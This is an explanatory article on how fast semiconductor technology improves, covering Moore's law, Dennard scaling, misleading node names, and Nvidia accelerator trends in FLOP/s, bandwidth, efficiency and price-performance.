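# How fast semiconductor technology improves, and why observers underestimate it

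## What is improving in a chip, and how is the pace measured?

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit. A factory forms the circuit's parts together on the silicon instead of wiring them up one at a time. The most important parts are transistors. One of the first chips, from the early 1960s, had four; an advanced processor now has tens of billions. Engineers and economists have been forecasting chip progress since the 1960s, with mixed success. Some predicted the end of transistor shrinking decades too early, and others expected clock speeds that chips never reached. Whether people generally underestimate chip progress depends heavily on which property of the chip they have in mind, because "progress" can refer to several very different ones.

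### Transistors and printing

A transistor is a switch without moving parts. Current enters at a terminal called the source, runs through a channel of silicon and leaves at the drain. A third terminal, the gate, lies against the channel, and the voltage on it turns the current on or off. A good switch passes plenty of current when on, leaks very little when off, and changes state fast (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Four transistors make a NAND gate, a circuit with two inputs whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Engineers use "gate" both for the terminal and for these small logic circuits. Six transistors make one cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. Everything else in a processor is a larger arrangement of transistors.

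Manufacturers print these structures with light. They coat a wafer, a polished silicon disc, with a light-sensitive film called resist. A machine then projects the image of a mask, which holds the pattern for one layer, onto the film. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist and leaves the rest as a stencil, through which the factory etches material away or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory then strips the resist and starts on the next layer, which has to line up with the last. Gordon Moore, who helped found Fairchild Semiconductor and later Intel, recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that Fairchild's idea for a flat transistor waited a couple of years because nobody there could yet align four masks. An advanced chip may have fifteen or more layers of wiring alone. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV)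 light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). According to Always Be Curious, the standard EUV machines can resolve details as small as 13 nm.

Chipmaking's economics stem from the fact that one exposure prints every transistor in its field at once. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that, for most of the industry's history, the cost of making a chip was nearly independent of the number of components on it. Halving the area of a transistor therefore gave manufacturers two transistors for about the price of one.

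### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore was Fairchild's director of research when *Electronics* magazine asked him for a ten-year forecast of the industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) bases its forecast on the cost per component. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper at first, because the same silicon and package hold more of them. Past some point the cost per component rises again, because a more complex chip is more likely to have a defect, and a single defect can ruin it. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975.

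That is the first form of Moore's law: the number of components on a chip, at the complexity where each component costs least, doubles every year. A component could be a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. The evidence was very thin. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an article on the forecast, describes a line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reasonably objects that many later discussions drop the cost condition and treat the law as a statement about the largest circuit anyone can build. Moore's own later papers also plot the most complex chips on the market. He defended the switch by pointing out that costs rise so steeply past the minimum that the two component counts cannot be far apart.

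The 1965 article also has a short passage on heat. Would tens of thousands of components on one chip not simply cook? Moore thought not, since a smaller structure could run faster "for the same power per unit area". In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into an exact rule, now known as Dennard scaling, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the derivation in a few lines. The power that a patch of chip turns into heat is proportional to

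number of gates × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

where capacitance measures how much charge a gate and its wiring take up per volt, and the clock rate is how often they switch. Now divide every length by a factor κ, and divide the voltage by κ as well. Each gate takes up 1/κ² of its old area, so κ² times as many fit in the patch. Shorter wires cut the capacitance to 1/κ. The delay of a gate falls to 1/κ, so the clock can run κ times as fast. The voltage squared falls to 1/κ². Multiply:

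κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Power per unit area stays constant. A typical generation had a scaling factor of κ = 1.4, which gives twice as many gates in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, with the same heat. The energy of each switching event (capacitance times voltage squared) falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7.

All of this depends on scaling the voltage too. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales, the product is κ² instead of 1, so the heat per area doubles with each generation. Real chips never followed the rule exactly. The National Research Council notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Horowitz, Alon and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry had not followed the rule completely. But until about 2005 it held well enough to make chip design unusually forgiving, because,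 as Moore put it, "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously."

The second form of Moore's law came ten years after the first, in Moore (1975), *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The paper divides the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, among three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mostly squeezing out the empty space between components. Of the sixteen doublings in sixteen years, larger chips supplied a little over four, finer lines five, and cleverness nearly seven.

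Cleverness was about to run out. The newest memory chips had almost no empty space left, and Moore allowed at most another factor of four from that source. Without it, nine-odd doublings in sixteen years come to one every 21 months or so. Moore's own wording was looser: the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years", by the end of the decade. This is the version people usually mean today. (How both forecasts fared is a separate matter.)

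Many people know a third version, with a doubling every 18 months, but it isn't Moore's. "I never said 18 months," Moore complained in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American. In an account that The Chip Letter quotes, he attributes the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague. House reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, the *performance* of computers would double every 18 months. Doubling in two years is growth of 41% a year and doubling in 18 months is 59%, so a speed-up of 12% a year covers the difference. That speed-up came from Dennard scaling, so House's version, unlike Moore's, also depended on that trend.

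### The measures

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. The number of transistors per chip, by contrast, also grows when the chip gets larger. By The Chip Letter's figures, an Intel 8080 processor of the mid-1970s covered 20 square millimetres and Apple's M1 Max covers 425, so size alone accounts for about a factor of 20 in the growth in transistor count between them. In *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), Samuel K. Moore gives densities of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre for processors at what the industry called 7 nm, and 286 million for an SRAM array at 5 nm. Part of that gap is progress between generations, and the rest arises because SRAM is a regular grid that packs tightly, while logic needs room for irregular wiring. A density figure therefore means little unless the kind of circuit is specified. Mark Bohr of Intel proposed using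 a weighted average of two common logic circuits and reporting SRAM separately. Arm, which designs processors, gave up on a single figure and measures blocks of finished designs instead.

Clock rate is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, now usually measured in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). For decades, buyers used it as shorthand for speed. It still matters for work that must be done one step at a time, but it is a poor guide to the speed of chips that do thousands of things in parallel.

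The usual measure of arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Scientific simulation has traditionally used 64 bits. Accelerators, the chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, mostly use 16, 8 or even 4. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their number of digits, so shorter numbers allow many more operations on the same silicon. For example, a hypothetical chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and its successor might be advertised at 4,000 trillion at 8 bits. If halving the bits accounts for a factor of two, the successor is only twice as fast at 16 bits. The shorter format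 helps only users whose calculations tolerate the lower precision. Data sheets also quote peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

One reason they seldom do is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between a processor and its memory. An accelerator with 1,000 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 5 trillion bytes per second (round numbers again) must perform 200 operations on every byte it fetches, or some of its arithmetic units sit idle. If the next model triples the arithmetic but only doubles the bandwidth, the requirement rises to 300. Always Be Curious argues that the bottleneck in modern AI accelerators is supplying data, not computing. To increase bandwidth, makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor.

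Operations per joule measures energy efficiency. It is equivalent to FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is a joule per second, and like FLOP/s it needs a stated number format. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking the transistors was enough to improve it 2.7 times per generation. Moving data also uses energy. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that representing a bit in the wires between chips takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside a chip. A designer can therefore improve efficiency without changing the transistors, by keeping data close to where it is processed.

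Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar buys, after adjusting for inflation. It is probably the measure that matters most to people outside the industry, and it is the messiest. An analyst has to choose between list price, street price and hourly rent, and between the bare chip and the whole server. Prices also include the seller's profit margin, so a shortage can make price-performance stall even while the engineering improves rapidly. Price-performance also doesn't simply track cost per transistor. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review shows that cost per transistor followed the Moore's law line from 2004 to about 2012 and then levelled off, but performance per dollar can keep rising when designers use the same transistors in circuits specialised for one kind of work.

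### Why "3 nm" is not a length

Readers of technology news will know these measures less well than the names of process nodes, the generations of chip manufacturing, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The names began as measurements. Samuel Moore explains that through the 1970s and 1980s, the length of a transistor's gate was about equal to the half-pitch of the wiring (half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next), and that shared number gave the node its name. Each generation cut it by 30%, which doubled the density, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half.

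In the mid-1990s the two dimensions diverged, because chipmakers shrank gates faster than wires to gain speed. The "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's "22 nm" chips had gates 26 nm long, a half-pitch of 40 nm and fins (the upright slivers of silicon that form the channel) 8 nm wide. No feature on the chip measured 22 nm, but marketing departments continued the sequence of node names. McLellan (2020), in *DAC 2020*, reports that Philip Wong, chief scientist of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, considers the old yardstick "all but obsolete" and density the measure that matters. According to EDACafe (2020), the 2020 edition of the IRDS, the industry's published roadmap of future chip dimensions, made the same complaint. Its editors calculated that the "5 nm" generation was really an 18 nm node by the old definition.

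The labels overstate how much transistors have shrunk. A fair estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy is the gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) times the metal pitch (the same for wires). For "5 nm", the IRDS gave pitches of 48 nm and 36 nm. For "2 nm", the current generation, the 2026 roadmap of the Belgian research institute imec gives 48 nm and 22 nm. If the names were lengths, a "2 nm" transistor would take up less than a sixth of the area of a "5 nm" one, but the pitches suggest about three fifths. The comparison is rough, because two different bodies drew up the figures for generic processes and designers also save space in other ways, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

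Node labels don't match across companies. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* puts Intel's 18A in the same class as imec's "2 nm". But the densest version of 18A needs about a quarter more area than imec's "2 nm", measured by gate pitch times the height of a standard logic cell, a common proxy for density.

Node names therefore exaggerate the gain from one generation to the next. They also make the end of shrinking look closer than it is, since 1 nm is barely the width of five silicon atoms, while transistor gates are still nearly 50 nm apart.

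### Converting growth rates

Sources state the pace of improvement as annual growth, as a doubling time, or as a multiple over some period. Five years is a convenient span for comparing them. If a measure grows by a fraction g each year, or equivalently doubles every T years, then

five-year factor = (1 + g)⁵ = 2^(5/T)

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Five-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore, 1965) | 100% | 32 |
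| 18 months (House, performance) | 59% | 10 |
| 2 years (Moore, 1975) | 41% | 5.7 |
| 3 years | 26% | 3.2 |

In his 1965 article, Moore expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth in five years. By the same formula, that is a halving every 18 months. The famous 18-month figure therefore does match one of Moore's forecasts, but the match is a coincidence and the forecast was for cost.

Small disagreements about the annual rate become large disagreements about the result. Over ten years, improvement of 41% a year gives a factor of 32, while 59% gives about 100. The formula also assumes a smooth curve, but chips improve in steps. Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers now bring out a full new node about every three years. If each node doubled density, a five-year window would include either one step or two, depending on when it began, so the measured factor would be 2 or 4 rather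 than the 3.2 in the table.

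## How much do chips improve in five years?

Between 2016 and 2025, the number of 16-bit operations that Nvidia's best accelerator can perform per second rose about 118-fold, or 14-fold every five years. Its memory became about ten times as fast, or 3.7 times every five years. The peak clock rate of a desktop processor rose by about a third over the whole nine years. Observers who follow only one of these measures will therefore get very different ideas of how fast chips improve, depending on which one they follow.

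### Five-year factors since 1995

A comparison over thirty years needs two kinds of chip, most naturally the desktop processor up to 2005 and the graphics processing unit (GPU) after that. The GPU began as a chip for drawing images and is now the dominant kind of accelerator. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of its models since 2006. Three of those models came out at nine-year intervals. The newest generation, Rubin, can be added to the comparison because Nvidia has published the chip's specifications and announced on 17 November 2026 that its Rubin system had shipped.

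| Chip | Year | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 0.35 (32-bit) | 77 |
| P100 | 2016 | 19 (16-bit) | 732 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 (16-bit), 14,000 (4-bit) | 7,700 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 (16-bit), 35,000 (4-bit) | 19,200 |

Raising a nine-year factor to the power 5/9 converts it to a five-year factor. The next table does this for the two later periods so that all four columns show five-year factors. Moore's two-year doubling would give 5.7 in every cell.

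| Measure | 1995–2000 | 2000–2005 | 2007–2016 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 7.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Clock rate (desktop processors) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Accelerator FLOP/s, fixed format | – | – | 6.2 | 14 |
| Accelerator FLOP/s, lowest format | – | – | 9.2 | 39 |
| Accelerator memory bandwidth | – | – | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Operations per joule | 8.7 | 3.8 | 5 | 6 |
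| Price-performance | – | – | 4.1 | 7.4 |

The transistor row starts with three Intel processors: the Pentium Pro of 1995 (5.5 million transistors), the Pentium 4 of 2000 (42 million) and the Pentium D of 2005 (230 million). It continues with the C870 (681 million), the P100 (15.3 billion) and the B300 (208 billion). Growth stayed close to Moore's rate until 2016 and then fell below it, even though the B300's count includes two large pieces of silicon that work as one chip.

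Clock rate fared much worse. The Pentium Pro ran at up to 200 megahertz and the first Pentium 4 at 1.5 gigahertz, and by 2005 the fastest Pentium 4 had reached 3.8. Then the growth all but stopped. The Core i7-6700K, current in 2016, peaks at 4.2 gigahertz and the Core Ultra 9 285K, current in 2025, at 5.7. So the clock rate rose 19-fold in ten years and then 1.5-fold in twenty. (The third figure in that row covers 2005 to 2016.)

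The fixed-format row uses 32-bit arithmetic for the period up to 2016, because the C870 had nothing narrower, and 16-bit arithmetic after that. Growth in this row speeds up mostly because Nvidia began to build units specialised for AI, while growth in the transistor row slows down. The lowest-format row uses whichever format gives each chip its highest number, so it compares 32-bit with 16-bit operations in one period and 16-bit with 4-bit operations in the next. The P100 and Rubin are exactly two five-year windows apart, and the improvement per window is 15-fold at 16 bits, 43-fold at the lowest format and 5.1-fold for memory bandwidth.

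The energy and price rows draw on broader data than these few chips, and both need some explanation.

### Energy efficiency slowed down around 2000

The trend in computations per unit of electricity is named after Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computers. In an article for Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD estimated that peak efficiency, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour at full load, doubled about every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to 2000. Over that period, efficiency grew by a factor of more than ten billion. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, which reduced the improvement over five years from a factor of 8.7 to 3.8, and over ten years from a factor of 76 to 14.

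The slowdown looks much milder with a different definition of efficiency. Koomey and Naffziger estimate that computers typically run at full load only 1% to 2% of the time, so the relevant measure for a laptop's battery is the electricity the machine uses over a whole year, including while idle. They therefore divided an index of computing capability by an index of average power, and called the result typical-use efficiency. For AMD's notebook chips, it doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. A standard server benchmark also showed efficiency improving faster at low load from 2009 to 2016. It doubled every 1.7 years at a tenth of capacity, a factor of 7.7 in five years, and every 2.9 years at full load, a factor of 3.3.

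The slowdown was real for anyone running a computer at full load. The gains in typical use came mainly from switching off idle parts of the machine, and Koomey and Naffziger pointed out that this source of gains runs out as idle power approaches zero.

Peak efficiency is the better guide for data-centre accelerators, because they are expensive enough that their owners want to keep them busy. It has improved faster in accelerators than in ordinary processors. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years, a factor of 5.4 over five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit operations per watt grew 55% a year for the best Nvidia chip of each year. That is a five-year factor of 9.1, slightly better than the pace before 2000. Some of that growth comes from a change in number format,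 because their series uses 32-bit rates for chips released before 2016. At 32 bits throughout, their growth rates imply a five-year factor of about 6.5. Accelerators have therefore made up a good part of the lost pace, but probably not all of it.

### The growth of 102 Nvidia GPUs

The result of comparing two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen, so it is more robust to fit a trend through many. Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They recorded peak arithmetic rates at 16, 32 and 64 bits, memory size, memory bandwidth, launch price and thermal design power, a rating of the heat the cooling system has to handle. For each measure, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time, and the slope gives the annual growth rate. They did this for all the chips and then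 for only the best chip of each year.

| Measure | Annual growth, all GPUs | Doubling time, years | Five-year factor | Five-year factor, best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 1.43 | 11 | 14 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 1.67 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 64-bit FLOP/s, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 64-bit FLOP/s, chips with few | 20% | 3.79 | 2.5 | – |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
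| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Power | 5% | 15 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At 16 bits, the best chips improved by 69% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this is only a little slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling were both at full strength. For work that suits an accelerator, progress roughly returned to its old pace, which should surprise anyone who believes that computing hardware stopped improving quickly around 2005.

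Rapid improvement returned with accelerators, but they also brought a steep rise in price and power that customers in the 1990s did not face. Among the best Nvidia chips of each year, prices ranged from $1,300 to $55,000, and power rose from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 for the B300. Over five years, 16-bit arithmetic speed per dollar improved by a factor of about 4.9, well under half the factor for speed alone.

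Memory bandwidth has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. The C870 could perform 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the B300 can perform about 290. Rubin lowers the ratio to about 210 at 16 bits, because Nvidia increased memory bandwidth by more than 16-bit arithmetic speed.

Some users have seen no recent progress, even as chips have become faster for AI. Traditional scientific simulations, such as climate models, use 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia's performance in that format peaked in 2022, when the H100 reached 67 trillion operations per second. The B300 is so weak in this format that AMD's competing 2025 chip is 63 times as fast. Nvidia lists Rubin at 33 trillion, about half the speed of the H100 from four years earlier.

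The study's data have weaknesses. The computing speeds are theoretical peaks at a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly. Prices are not adjusted for inflation and are included for only 68 of the 102 chips, because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its most expensive products. The growth rates also differ somewhat from those calculated from the endpoints alone. From the C870 to the B300, speed grew by a factor of about 11 per five years, compared with 14 for the fitted trend, because the B300 was no faster at 16 bits than the chip before it.

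The larger disagreement is with other estimates, including several from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* estimates growth of 36% a year at 16 bits, which multiplies performance by 4.7 in five years, compared with 11 in the Nvidia study. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to two choices. Epoch gives little-used chips as much weight as popular ones in its sample of about 170 devices. It also separates ordinary arithmetic from tensor cores, the units Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply whole blocks of numbers. The Nvidia study uses the rate of each chip's fastest units, so it counts the arrival of tensor cores as progress.

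Pooling ordinary units and tensor cores seems right for measuring what an AI developer can get out of a chip, because the two take up space on the same silicon and designers have been trading one for the other. The separate series is still useful because a company can introduce tensor cores only once. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second, excluding tensor cores and narrower formats, grew by only about 20% a year, or a factor of 2.5 in five years.

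### Advertised gains are larger still

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, is at the other extreme. Under one version, chips improve 25-fold every five years. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, an early Blackwell chip. That rate is equivalent to about a 75-fold gain in five years.

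Both figures are genuine, but the P100's is for 16-bit operations and the B200's is for 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits twice should quadruple the rate. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because at least two of every four numbers are zero. This doubles the rate only for calculations that meet that condition. Dividing by four and then by two leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 21 times per five years. Extending the comparison by one year, to the B300, lowers the five-year factor to 14, because the 16-bit rate did not change that year.

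More recently, Nvidia claimed at Rubin's launch that the chip was five times as fast as Blackwell for running AI models and 3.5 times as fast for training them, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported. The fivefold claim is based on a rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second, which Nvidia's specifications now mark as a sparse figure. The Blackwell B200's sparse rate was 20,000 trillion, so Rubin is 2.5 times as fast when both rates are sparse. The training claim compares dense rates, meaning rates without sparsity.

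Even the dense gain depends on the format and on the choice of predecessor. Here is Rubin against the B300, the last chip before it:

| Measure | B300 | Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, trillion operations per second | 14,000 | 35,000 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.9 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 7.7 | 19.2 | 2.5 |
| Memory size, GB | 270 | 288 | 1.1 |

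The bandwidth is also lower than Nvidia first announced. CRN Asia reported 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's figure. The current specification is 19.2, which is still a large gain for a single generation. A forecaster who used the launch figure would have overestimated the bandwidth by about 15%.

### What a dollar buys

Estimates of price-performance have been the most confusing, partly because Epoch AI has published more than one. Its older analysis covers 470 GPU models, including gaming cards, that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI divided each model's 32-bit rate by its price and fitted a trend. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is a factor of 4.1 in five years, the figure in the 2007–2016 column above. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that AI researchers used and 2.95 years for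 the top performers. Epoch concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible given the data.

Epoch AI's current figure is 1.7 years. For each quarter since the start of 2023, it adds up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, and divides the total by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell more therefore count for more. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Doubling a chip's rate by halving the number of bits therefore doesn't raise its measured performance, which removes most of the inflation in Huang's law.

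By this measure, a dollar bought about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 7.3 in five years, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows the same rate.

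Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year after Blackwell chips arrived. Over five years, the first pace would multiply price-performance by 1.3 and the second by 32. An analyst writing in the summer of 2024 could have concluded from eighteen months of good data that the price of AI computing had stopped falling.

The quarterly figures show that the jump came from buyers switching to Blackwell products, which rose from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. Individual chips hardly became better value after their release. The H100 improved from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch's scale in almost three years, through inflation and a fall in its estimated price from $30,000 to $26,000. The GB200, a Blackwell product, went from 1.72 to 1.76 in its first year. The average can also move for reasons unrelated to engineering. In the first quarter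 of 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, a cut-down model that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, even though it delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100.

The confidence interval captures only part of the uncertainty. It reflects how far the twelve quarters scatter around the fitted line, but those quarters contain only one large change of generation, which is too few to estimate how often such changes happen.

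Why is the new doubling time so much shorter than the old one? The two analyses differ in almost every respect, and several of the differences push in the same direction:

- The older analysis used 32-bit rates, which largely miss tensor cores. The newer one uses each chip's bit-weighted peak, which includes them.
- Gaming cards, which make up much of the older sample, have no reason to improve at the same pace as chips built for AI.
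- One model, one vote was the older rule. Weighting by spending adds a second source of growth, because the average rises whenever buyers move to better chips.
- The older trend averages over fifteen years. The newer one covers three, and ends just after a jump.

So the two figures are compatible, and they don't prove that progress sped up from one to the other, though it may well have. Other estimates don't settle whether it did. Epoch AI's series for leading chips grew by 30% a year, a factor of 3.7 in five years, which is no faster than the old estimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41% a year for 16-bit operations per dollar, a factor of 5.5 in five years, and adjusting for inflation would raise that a little.

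Prices are also uncertain, because Epoch has to use reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what Nvidia's customers pay. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own use, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300, Nvidia's best product of 2025. Much of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, so the TPU is the better guide to what computing performance costs to produce, and the GB300 to what it costs to buy on the open market.

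A longer comparison makes the result less sensitive to a single jump. The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells together with a processor of its own. By Epoch's estimate, it delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of about 37 in nine years, and

37^(5/9) ≈ 7.4

per five years. This almost equals the 7.3 from the quarterly series, which is reassuring, although the two share their endpoint and their definition of performance.

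Changing only that definition changes the answer a great deal. At a fixed 16 bits, the B300's rate is about 118 times the P100's. Dividing by the same 5.5-fold price increase gives a 21-fold gain per dollar over the nine years, or 5.5-fold per five years, just short of Moore's two-year doubling. Counting raw operations at the lowest format each chip offers, the gain per dollar is about 134-fold, or 15-fold per five years. Users whose models work well with 4-bit numbers get close to the larger gain, while those who need 16 bits get about a third of it over five years.

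## Where do the gains come from when transistors shrink more slowly?

Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, transistor density rose about fivefold. Peak arithmetic speed rose 118-fold at 16 bits, and about 700-fold if the newer chip uses 4-bit numbers. Smaller transistors explain only part of the gain. The rest came from more silicon and power per chip, numbers with fewer bits, and circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the computation in running an AI model.

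### Splitting the gain into factors

According to Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016), the 300-watt version of the P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon and a top clock rate of 1.48 gigahertz. Nvidia rated it at 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than the 19 trillion for the version in the earlier tables. For the GPU in the GB300, Nvidia lists 208 billion transistors, power use of up to 1,400 watts, and dense rates of 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, put the silicon area at more than 1,600 square millimetres and show that the rate halves from 8 bits to 16, which makes the 16-bit rate 2,500 trillion.

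The clock rate has to be inferred. The full chip has 160 processing blocks, and each performs 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per cycle at 16 bits. If all the blocks are active, the chip needs about 1.9 billion cycles per second to reach 2,500 trillion operations per second.

| Factor, P100 to GB300 | 16-bit | 4-bit, raw count | 4-bit, weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
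| Silicon area per package | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Clock rate | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Number format | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 118 | 707 | 177 |

Density and area are easy to separate, and their product, a 13.6-fold increase in transistors, is well established. The fourth row is a residual. It includes the effect of the matrix circuits and of every other design change, such as larger caches (which lower it) and the removal of 64-bit units (which raises it).

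The last two columns differ only in how they treat the format. The format is one of the two largest factors in a raw count, but it contributes only a factor of 1.5 with Epoch AI's weighting by bits. The raw count is right for someone whose model works equally well at 4 bits. The weighted count is fairer for comparing how much the hardware itself has improved.

The table leaves out power because the extra transistors and faster clocks use the extra power, so including it would count the same gain twice. The power rating rose by a factor of 4.7, so the 118-fold gain at 16 bits can also be split into 4.7 times the power and 25 times as many operations per joule.

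In a Singapore lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally estimated that moving from 28 nm to 4 nm processes improved performance per watt only threefold. The P100 was already at 16 nm, so better transistors should account for less than a factor of 3 in that factor of 25, which leaves a factor of more than 8 for design.

Dally breaks down a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. He credits number formats with a factor of 32, the manufacturing process with 3, sparsity with 2 and a second piece of silicon with 2. That leaves a factor of about 13 for matrix instructions. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) divided an earlier thousandfold gain in the same way and credited matrix instructions with a close figure, 12.5.

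His process factor is smaller than the density factor in the table, even though it covers more years, because he measures the process by energy. Either measure is defensible, since density limits how many circuits fit on a chip and energy limits how many can run at once. But his list has no entry for power. The Nvidia K40, a card from the start of his period, drew 235 watts, and the first Blackwell chips draw up to 1,200, about five times as much. Blackwell's second piece of silicon can account for a doubling, but the remaining factor of about 2.5 must be included in his other factors, which therefore overstate the gains in efficiency.

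### Why shorter numbers help so much

A circuit that multiplies two numbers works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other and adds the results, so an n-bit multiplier needs n² one-bit products. In Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process, going from 8-bit to 32-bit whole numbers makes a multiplier 12 times as large and increases its energy use 15-fold. An adder, which handles each bit position only once, grows by a factor of less than 4.

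Floating-point numbers follow the same rule, but only their significant digits go through the multiplier, while the exponents are simply added. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits and a 16-bit number has 11, so the larger multiplier should need about

(24/11)² ≈ 4.8

times the area. Dally's figures give 4.7.

Tirumala and Wong's figures show that the rate per cycle of Nvidia's chips doubles, rather than quadruples, each time the number of bits halves. A likely reason is that the numbers still have to reach the multipliers, and a wire that carries a fixed number of bits per second can deliver only twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

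By that rule, going from 16 bits to 4 should have quadrupled the GB300's rate, but the gain was sixfold. The additional factor of 1.5 came between the first Blackwell chip and the GB300's version, which use the same process and the same number of transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the 64-bit rate fell from 40 trillion operations per second to 1.4 trillion, and the rate for 8-bit whole numbers fell from 4,500 trillion to 319 trillion. Nvidia seems to have traded speed in formats that its AI customers rarely use for more 4-bit arithmetic, and it also raised the power limit by 200 watts.

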